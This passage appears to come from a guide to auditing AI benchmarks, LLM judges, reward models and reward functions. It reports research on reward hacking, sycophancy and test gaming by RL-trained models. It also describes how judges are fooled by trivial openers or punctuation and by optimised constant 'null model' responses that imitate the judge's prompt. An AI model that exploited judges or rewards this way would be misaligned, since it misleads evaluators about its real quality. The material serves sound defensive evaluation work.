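Zhang and colleagues then let the models make the decisions and scored the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored between 0.000 and 0.974. In a test with seven of the models, changing only the scorer left them all tied, because the old scaffold still made the decisions for them. Changing only the scaffold was not enough either, because the old scorer hid many of the differences. An auditor who had tried only the empty submission would have fixed the scorer but still had a benchmark that could not rank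 models.

### Benchmarks with a floor built in

Some recent benchmarks include trivial agents in their design. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-GYM*, give an agent a customer's working system and ask it to improve it. One task, for instance, concerns a program that decides which drilling delays a contractor has to pay for. The scorer runs the delivered system on new data and computes

uplift = (delivered − unchanged) / (reference − unchanged)

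where each term is the customer's own measure of success, for the agent's system, the original system and an expert's solution. It then subtracts a charge for the staff time that the agent used. An agent that does nothing gets exactly zero, and one that makes matters worse gets less. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below zero on 79 of the 95 tasks. The charge for staff time explains some of these results, but the systems that Mistral Small 4 delivered were worse than the originals on 51 tasks even before the charge. A plain success rate would have counted all of these as ordinary failures.

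Yang and colleagues also set score limits in advance. They admit a task only if the expert's solution scores at least 0.95 and doing nothing scores 0. Following the customer's request to the letter may score at most 0.2, unless the request is both correct and complete. Shortcuts, such as guessing round-number thresholds or referring every uncertain decision to a person, may score at most 0.8. This last limit is loose, because a permitted shortcut could score higher than the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 0.56. The number of tasks solved, 14 for Opus 5.5, is better protected because a solved task needs a score of at least 0.8 and no serious incident.

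*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has agents take ten behavioural experiments in a web browser. The score out of 100 combines whether the agent finished, how accurate it was compared with people, and whether its answers show patterns that the experiment reliably produces in people. A script that presses a random valid key averaged 31.3 over 100 sessions. Just over half of that was credit for finishing. The script finished every session, which none of the four main models did. The best of the four averaged 58.6. The weakest, a Qwen model, averaged 26.4, less than the random script, mainly because it abandoned so many sessions.

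The floor ranged from 23.9 to 40.9 across experiments, so the average floor can mislead. In a foraging game where the player decides when to leave a patch for a new one, the floor was 32.6, and all four models averaged less. They hardly ever left a patch and scored worse than random key presses.

After the random script's first run, Fernandez and colleagues tightened two criteria, dropped one and replaced another because random answers met them too easily. In the published version, the script meets each criterion in fewer than half of its sessions. But random behaviour exposes only some faults. An earlier version of the accuracy score gave more credit the more often an agent stayed in its patch, although staying is better only up to a point. The models stayed on 96 percent of their decisions and scored well. A script that always stays would have revealed the problem at once, so constant agents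 are worth running alongside random ones.

*DrugTargetWorld* shows why floors should be reported for each task. The benchmark gives 15 points to a missing submission when there is no drug target to find, which is true of only one of its 20 simulated worlds. If a missing submission earns nothing in the other 19, its average is 0.75 out of 100. That looks negligible beside the best agent's 40, but it hides the one world in which the score is misleading.

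Other parts of the same benchmark have a floor by design. Agents can earn up to 10 points for a measure of disease that correlates with the true severity, which they never see. An agent that reproduces a standard measure from heart scans earns nothing, because points start at the correlation that measure achieves in that world. Points reach the maximum at a correlation of 0.85. A correlation of 0.80 earns 4.4 points where the standard measure achieves 0.76, and 8.9 where it achieves only 0.40.

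The benchmark also asks whether a drug should inhibit or activate each protein that causes the disease. The answer "unknown" earns half credit, which is what a guess earns on average. By that formula alone, an agent could nominate all 2,941 proteins, mark each one "unknown" and get 10 of the 20 points for direction, although at most 0.2 percent of its nominations would be right. *DrugTargetWorld* limits the number of claims, which should restrict this behaviour, and a short script could measure by how much.

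### Hiding part of the input

Trivial agents ignore the task, so they don't reveal shortcuts that depend on reading some of it. A *partial-input baseline* is a model that is given each question without the part that the question is supposed to test. If it scores much higher than the best constant answer, the remaining part is enough to predict many of the answers.

The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right on about 67 percent of one large dataset and 53 percent of another, where always giving the same answer would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues,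 such as putting "nobody" or "never" into contradictions. The model that solved LIBERO's robot tasks without reading the instructions is a more recent example.

A similar test for benchmarks with images is to have a model answer the questions without seeing them. But an off-the-shelf model will exploit only the clues it has already learned, and a model trained on similar questions may learn others. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that designers should train a language model on the text of their own test questions (*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, 2025).

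Training on test data normally makes a score worthless, so the procedure needs cross-validation. For the refund benchmark, the auditor would divide the 100 requests into five groups of 20, train a model on the customers' messages in four groups, and test it on the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives every request a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its answer. Such a model would probably learn that messages about faults usually lead to refunds, and score about 80, compared with 60 for always granting refunds. The individual predictions also show which requests can be decided correctly from the message alone.

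A drop in the score when part of the input is removed does not necessarily show that the agent used that part to do the task itself. Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots from four of their experiments and left the agents with the page's text. Scores fell by 31 to 53 percent, and the fall was statistically significant on three of the four. One experiment, about recognising phishing emails, had all its content in the text, yet its score fell by 49 percent. The largest fall was on an experiment about the direction of moving dots, and a single screenshot cannot show motion. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the agents probably used the screenshots to find their way around the page. Without these two experiments for comparison, they could easily have concluded that the agents were using the images to do the tasks.

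Some researchers object that a partial-input model may be reasoning well. People can guess that the banana in a picture is yellow without seeing it, and a clerk who reads that a kettle arrived broken can reasonably expect a refund. On this view, a high partial-input score reflects regularities in the world, and removing them would make the benchmark less realistic.

The objection is right about the model, but it doesn't make the metric valid. Guessing that a banana is yellow may be sensible, but a correct guess doesn't show that an agent can see. Similarly, a high score on the refund benchmark is supposed to show that the agent applies the policy to each request, and the policy depends on the order as well as the message. A designer can keep the natural frequencies if the report gives separate results for the cases that a partial-input model gets wrong. An agent that looks at the order should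 do well on those too.

A high partial-input score does not prove that any particular system takes the shortcut, since a system that reads the whole input will also get those questions right. A low score does not rule out shortcuts either. Suppose an agent grants a refund whenever the amount in the customer's message matches the price in the order, and this is right 85 percent of the time. A model that sees only the messages or only the orders could not discover that rule.

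## Testing LLM judges and reward models

A database entry can show that an agent refunded an order, but not that it gave the customer the right reason. Suppose the online shop also wants to score the agent's replies, and uses a language model to accept or reject each one. An auditor can find the faults in a database check by reading its code, but nobody can tell from a language model's parameters which bad replies it will accept, so the auditor has to find them by experiment.

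The experiment that takes the least work is giving the judge a few fixed replies that cannot be correct. Editing real replies and measuring how the scores change takes more work, and searching for whatever scores highest takes the most. A judge that does well on the simpler experiments can still fail the more laborious ones.

### How a model produces a score

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) describes an LLM judge as a function of the samples to evaluate and a context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. The judge scores a single sample, picks the better of two, or ranks three or more. The model reads all of this input as one text and predicts what comes next, and a program turns the prediction into a number. Anything in the text can therefore affect the score, including the length, layout and order of the answers.

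A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response i beats response j depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

A response whose reward is one point higher than another's has a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point difference raises that to 88 percent. Only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 3 is meaningless unless it is compared with the rewards ordinary responses get.

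Training rewards a reward model for using any feature that correlates with people's preferences, whether or not it is the reason for them. Length is the best-known example. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, people preferred the longer of two responses 64% of the time, according to figures in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). A reward model that could see only which response was longer would best fit these preferences by scoring the longer one 0.58 points higher. Favouring length is reasonable while longer answers tend to contain more information, but it becomes a flaw once a system learns to add words without adding information. LLM judges also favour length, with GPT-4 picking the longer response 68% of the time and Llama 3 70B picking it 78% of the time.

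### Fixed inputs

In the easiest test, the auditor submits the same worthless response to every question and counts how often the judge accepts it. This is the trivial-agent test again, except that the auditor chooses the response for its likely effect on a language model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, a reference answer and the response of the model being trained, which earned a reward whenever the judge answered "yes". The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

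Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such inputs on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers, including the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the percentage of these worthless responses that some of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Average | Highest for one input on one question set |
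|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with truncated answers added to its training | 0.1 | 2.9 |

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a colon 24.4 percent of the time and a blank space 35.9 percent of the time. (The paper's text gives "up to 35%" for punctuation, but its detailed results show that figure for the blank space.) The rates depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 accepted the blank space on 57.7 percent of problems from MATH, a harder set, but on none of the questions in a mixed-subject set. An auditor should use the questions that the judge will mark, because a low rate on other questions may not carry over.

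Blocking these ten strings would not help much, because similar phrases also work. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1 percent of the GSM8K problems. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on the mixed-subject set from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better for mathematics, because the judge then has only two answers to compare. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6 percent to zero. It fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to mark the answer.

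The most successful fix was more training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 examples from an existing set of 160,000 marked answers, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically restate the problem, so the team labelled them all as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the original 160,000 answers plus these 20,000. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model as a judge, which cut the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent even without the truncated answers (last rows of the table). Adding those answers removed most of what was left.

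A judge could also accept few worthless responses by rejecting nearly everything, so a repaired judge needs to be tested on honest answers too. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest worthless responses in its family, but its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.10, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The repaired judge had a kappa of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o.

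The newest judges in the study, o1 and Claude 4, accepted far fewer of the inputs on average than Llama 3 70B, but each still had a high acceptance rate for at least one combination of input and question set. Models released since mid-2025 may do better or worse, and the test is cheap enough to repeat with every new judge. If a judge accepts none of 300 attempts, its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 1 percent, which may be too high for a judge that supplies training rewards.

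### Controlled edits

Most bad replies look more plausible than a reply that contains only a colon. The auditor can test which features of a real reply affect the judge's score by changing one feature, keeping correctness fixed, and comparing the two scores.

1. Collect replies that people have already marked as correct or wrong.
2. Write a second version of each, changing only its length, its style or how confident it sounds.
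3. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test check that the edit left the correctness unchanged.
4. Score both versions, and score the originals a second time to see how much the judge varies by itself.
5. Report the results for correct and wrong replies separately.

For the refund benchmark, suppose the shop collects 50 correct and 50 wrong replies. The results below are invented.

| Version | Accepted among 50 correct | Accepted among 50 wrong |
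|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 6 |
| Original, scored again | 45 | 6 |
| Padded to twice the length | 48 | 15 |
| Doubts replaced with certainty | 47 | 11 |
| Cut to the essential sentence | 38 | 5 |

Padding helps wrong replies much more than correct ones. Suppose that, after padding, the judge accepted ten wrong replies it had rejected and rejected one it had accepted. If padding had no effect, a split at least that uneven among 11 changed verdicts would happen only about 1 percent of the time. The judge also rejects 12 concise, correct replies, so an agent trained on its verdicts would probably learn to pad its replies.

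If the judge compares two replies, the auditor should also run the comparison with their order swapped. A judge that favours the first reply will then pick the other one. AlpacaEval randomises the order because of this bias. Randomising removes the average advantage of coming first, but individual verdicts are still unreliable.

### Correcting a score for length

On AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of the model's responses that the judge prefers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how easily length could change this score by prompting models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9 percent against its own normal responses when told to be concise, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

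They corrected the score with a regression, which estimates how much each of several features contributes to the judge's preference. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The θ term is the difference between the models. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

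To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions. This estimates the score if both models' responses were equally long. For example, an invented model might have a θ term of −0.4, with φ = 0.8 and responses one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving out the difficulty term, the judge prefers this model with probability logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 55 percent. Without the length term, the probability drops to logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent, so the model was winning because its answers were longer.

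The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The correction had less effect on other models. Claude 2.1 still scored 12.1 points higher when it was detailed than when it was concise, down from 15.2 points before the correction. Some of that gap may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful.

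The correction has two weaknesses. A developer could deliberately cut short the answers that a model does badly on, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and adjusts the model's score upwards. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ to discourage this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short responses from every model to separate the effect of length from the model's quality, but AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has them.

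### A constant response that beat real models

Zheng and colleagues attacked the corrected score with a *null model*, a program that gives the same response to every instruction. They first tried persuasive responses, such as a claim to have met all the criteria. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred these less than 1 percent of the time.

A response that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt worked much better. The judge treated a fake comparison between two empty answers, contained in the response, as the real one. The wording also exploited the judge's position bias, so the response won whether it was listed first or second. This handmade version had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8 percent.

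Zheng and colleagues improved it by adding a string of tokens in front, which they refined by random search. Each step of the search makes a small change to the string, has the judge score the result on several instructions, and keeps the change if the null model's average chance of winning goes up. They used only ten instructions, all from a public dataset and none from AlpacaEval, so keeping a benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped them. Similar attacks worked on two other benchmarks that use LLM judges.

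| Benchmark | Handmade response | After random search | Best verified model in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the attack on AlpacaEval more successful. The null model's win rate was 76.9 percent before the correction, almost ten points lower than after it. Its response was short, and the regression raises the scores of short responses to offset the judge's bias toward long ones. A null model also produces responses of only one length, which makes it hard for the regression to separate length from quality. More fundamentally, the correction removes only the effect of length, and the attack used a different feature.

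Zheng and colleagues tested two simple defences, and both failed. The first was to keep the judge's exact prompt secret and publish a paraphrase. With Llama 3 8B as judge, a response they had optimised on paraphrases still won 92.1 percent of comparisons under the real prompt. The second was a filter for improbable text, with its threshold set to pass all of GPT-4 Turbo's normal responses, but it also passed the handmade response.

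Testing a judge with fixed inputs alone can miss serious weaknesses. The handmade response that was effective against GPT-4 Turbo won only 0.4 percent of comparisons when Llama 3 70B was the judge, so an auditor who stopped there would have called Llama robust. After random search, the win rate was 95.1 percent.

### Optimising against a reward model

A search can find exploits that nobody thought of. The simplest search is *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning is a stronger one. Finding out when either method starts to make responses worse requires measuring their true quality as the optimisation gets stronger, and asking people to judge them at every stage is expensive.

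Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the starting model to the optimised one. For each response that the optimised model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that response is under the optimised model than under the starting one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed

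R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. Roughly, α is the benefit of the first steps and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it behaves like this:

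| Responses generated (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising. A developer who looked only at the proxy would choose n = 60,000 and lose a third of the improvement available at n = 147. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at d = 2.72 and is back to zero at d = 7.39. Distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain.

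Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it cannot be correct near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

These curves are averages, and results for single questions are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model also scored above the sponge, so the gold model can evidently be wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

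Later work has supported their result, though always using a model's judgements in place of people's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

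Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The limit on K reflects how far the optimised model can move towards better responses. The limit on M arises because the data say nothing about responses that appear in none of the comparisons, so choosing among those is no better than guessing. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Leaving aside how relevant the comparisons are to each prompt, a developer who wants to double the safe amount of optimisation would have to square the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000.

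They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact form for that proxy. It does rule out gains that rise in proportion to the data, because a proportional fit explained only 57.1 percent.

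An auditor can draw a rough version of the curve for a real scorer. The auditor generates 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, picks the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and has people grade the picks without seeing their scores. This takes at most 500 human judgements. If the human grades stop improving at 16 while the scores keep rising, the scorer is unsuitable for choosing among more than about 16 responses, and a training run that optimises for its scores needs human checks from early on.

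Collecting new labels during training can delay the peak. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With the invented coefficients above, using two rounds would raise the score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

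### Training an adversary

Training can also produce a constant answer that scores well. BLEURT is a learned metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training, which trains a translation system to raise the metric's expected score, and found sentences that score well whatever the reference is. They are similar to the null model's response, except that they came from ordinary optimisation instead of being designed by hand.

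*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets two models against each other to find exploits. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier meant to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so training pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet detect.

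The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the final layer computes the score, rather than the responses themselves. Among high-scoring responses, the score barely distinguished good responses from exploits, averaging 0.91 for good responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's estimated probability that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. The reward model's activations therefore contain information about exploits that its score leaves out.

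Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model and multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability, so that suspected exploits earned little. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming is the rate at which it exploits the tests for a coding task.

| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Test gaming (%) |
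|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Reward model with the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

Retraining on known exploits, the same kind of repair that Zhao and colleagues used for their judge, removed less than half of the test gaming here. This may be because Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge on fixed inputs, whereas reinforcement learning could exploit new weaknesses in the retrained reward model. The Auditor did better, but test gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. That measurement came from an LLM judge, GPT-4, which has its own weaknesses.

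The Auditor needs access to the reward model's internals, so it can't be used with a judge available only as an online service. The Auditor also stays fixed while the new model trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it. But the reward model and the Auditor together are still a metric, and a longer or stronger training run might find exploits that get past both.

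The Hacker is useful in an audit even without the Auditor. A team can train one against its reward model, read the responses that score highest, and see what they have in common. The team should also test the Hacker on other tasks, because learning to game one task can lead to other bad behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on test gaming, its sycophancy rate also rose, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent.

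### Ensembles and shared errors

One defence is to use an *ensemble* of several judges or reward models, since an exploit would have to fool most of them at once. In the table above, averaging several reward models removed about half of the increase in sycophancy and three-fifths of the increase in length, but under a third of the increase in test gaming. It also reduced quality in the sycophancy experiment, where the model's helpfulness score was 66.9, compared with 79.2 for ordinary training. Beigi and colleagues took this method from Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 paper had concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

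How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10 percent of wrong replies, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts 2.8 percent. If the same replies fool all three, it still accepts 10 percent. For reward models, suppose each one's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of k models then has an error variance of

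ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of five equally noisy models reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model if their errors are independent, but only to 0.68 times if the correlation between their errors is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6 times.

Models trained on the same preference data tend to share errors. If the people who labelled the data favoured confident answers, every model will probably learn to favour them. Some methods look for exploits in the responses on which an ensemble's members disagree, but Beigi and colleagues note that this misses exploits that rely on a bias all the members share. Asking one judge five times works even less well than using several models, because only the random part of the judge's errors can cancel out. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours exploits that every member scores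 highly.

The shop can measure how much the two judges' errors overlap before it pays for the second one. Suppose it gives both judges 200 wrong replies and each accepts 20. If their errors were independent, they should both accept about two of the same replies. If they accept 12 of the same replies, the second judge catches only 8 of the first judge's 20 errors. A judge from another company, or one that is given the order but not the customer's message, may share fewer errors with the first. The shop should repeat the count on replies from a best-of-n search against the first judge, because those are closer to what a system in training would produce.

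## Checking a reward function before training on it

A reward function is the rule that gives a reinforcement-learning system its reward at each step. Developers often write it by hand in a few lines of arithmetic, so an auditor can work out the reward a behaviour would get without training anything. This makes it easier to check than an LLM judge or a learned reward model.

### Comparing trajectories by hand

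A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of one attempt. Its *return* is the total of its rewards, and training adjusts the system to get a higher return on average. Most training algorithms also discount, meaning that later rewards count for less. With steps numbered from 0 and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at that step. If γ is 0.99, a point at step 100 is worth about 0.37 of a point at the start.

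The basic test takes an afternoon:

1. Write out a handful of trajectories, some good and some bad. Include easy degenerate behaviours such as doing nothing, looping and quitting early.
2. Ask someone who knows the goal to rank them without seeing the rewards.
3. Compute each return, using the discount and time limit that training will use.
4. Look for pairs in the wrong order.

A single reversed pair shows that the reward function has a flaw. A correct order is weaker evidence, because it covers only the trajectories on the list.

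In an invented lap game with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing earns 100 points and ends the game, and a good driver finishes at step 20. A car can also circle a ring of reappearing bonus markers near the start and collect 3 points per step. A designer who compares only 100 points with 3 might underestimate the ring's effect.

Circling has a higher discounted return than finishing if it lasts at least 32 steps. Finishing is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 points, at the start. Circling for n steps is worth 300 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 80.3 points after 31 steps and 82.5 after 32, and approaches 300 if the car never stops. An agent that learns this game well will therefore keep circling and not finish the race, like the boat in CoastRunners.

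### Horizon, discount and termination

The answer depends on rules that people often leave out when describing a reward function. In the next table, one or two of these rules change at a time. A crash ends the game and carries no penalty of its own.

| Rules | Drive straight to the finish | Circle until the game ends | Best behaviour found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, γ = 0.99 | 81.8 | 300 | Circle for ever |
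| No time limit, γ = 0.9 | 12.2 | 30 | Circle for ever |
| Limit of 200 steps, γ = 0.99 | 81.8 | 259.8 | Circle for 179 steps, then finish: 263.9 |
| Limit of 25 steps, γ = 0.99 | 81.8 | 66.7 | Circle for 4 steps, then finish: 90.4 |
| Finishing starts a new lap, and points keep adding up | 430 | 300 | Race lap after lap |
| Charge of 5 points for each step before the finish | −9.3 | −200 | Crash at once: −5 |

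Under a short time limit, finishing scores higher than circling, but wasting four steps before finishing scores higher still. An auditor who compared only pure finishing with pure circling would have approved this version of the game.

Without a time limit, changing the discount cannot make finishing the better strategy. The value of γ most favourable to finishing is about 0.95, and even then finishing would have the higher return only if the ring gave less than 1.8 points per step. At 0.99, the ring would have to give less than 0.82.

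The last row shows a fix that creates a new problem. A designer who sees the car circling might penalize it for each time step, which makes circling a bad strategy. But the penalty also makes finishing worth less than crashing on the first step, because a crash stops the penalties. Anyone who changes a reward function should therefore recompute every return, including those that were in the right order before.

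### Eight checks from autonomous driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of reasoning into eight checks and applied them to 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is a warning.

1. The function rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, and nobody has shown that this is safe.
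2. It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. Trained agents behave badly in a way that the function pays for.
5. It leaves out an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
6. It counts one outcome twice, for example by charging for collisions and also for repairs.
7. Its designers adjusted it until the agent trained well.
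8. The published description omits the time limit, the discount or other parts of the problem.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They had enough detail to compute both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher return. They left out discounting, reasoning that it is usually part of the training method and not the task. An auditor can rank the two cars with and without discounting, since the undiscounted returns show what the designer asked for and the discounted ones show which behaviour training will favour.

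The third check puts a number on risk. Suppose a policy completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. The reward function is indifferent between this policy and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For an invented example, let the car earn 1 point per kilometre and lose 100 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, success is worth 10 points, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked is worth 0. Solving for p gives 95/105, or about 0.905, which is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

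kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here the result is (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 kilometres. Any car that drives further than that between crashes earns more by driving than by staying parked. A designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes would have to set the penalty at a million points, which few people would guess from the code.

Even the strictest of the nine functions would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards. The papers date from 2021 or earlier and describe research prototypes, so the counts don't describe the cars on the road now. But they show how easily experienced researchers can publish a reward function without working out which behaviour it favours.

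Some designers keep the collision penalty low on purpose, because an untrained agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but recommend starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. With either approach, the final reward function still has the right tolerance for risk.

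The same calculation works wherever an agent has a safe default. Suppose the shop's refund agent gets 0 points for passing a request to a person, gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. It does best to decide whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If the shop wants it to decide only when it is at least 95 percent sure, the penalty for a wrong decision has to be 19 points.

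For the fourth check, an auditor takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computes the return for both versions. In the lap game with a 25-step limit, removing the four wasted steps lowers the return from 90.4 to 81.8, so the reward function rewards wasting steps.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used in those trials. It can also have hidden flaws, because the designers stop when the behaviour looks good, and an agent trained for longer may optimise the reward further.

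### Hints that no loop can exploit

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly included *reward shaping*, or extra rewards for steps towards the goal. Designers use shaping because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it by chance, and so has nothing to learn from. But the extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest.

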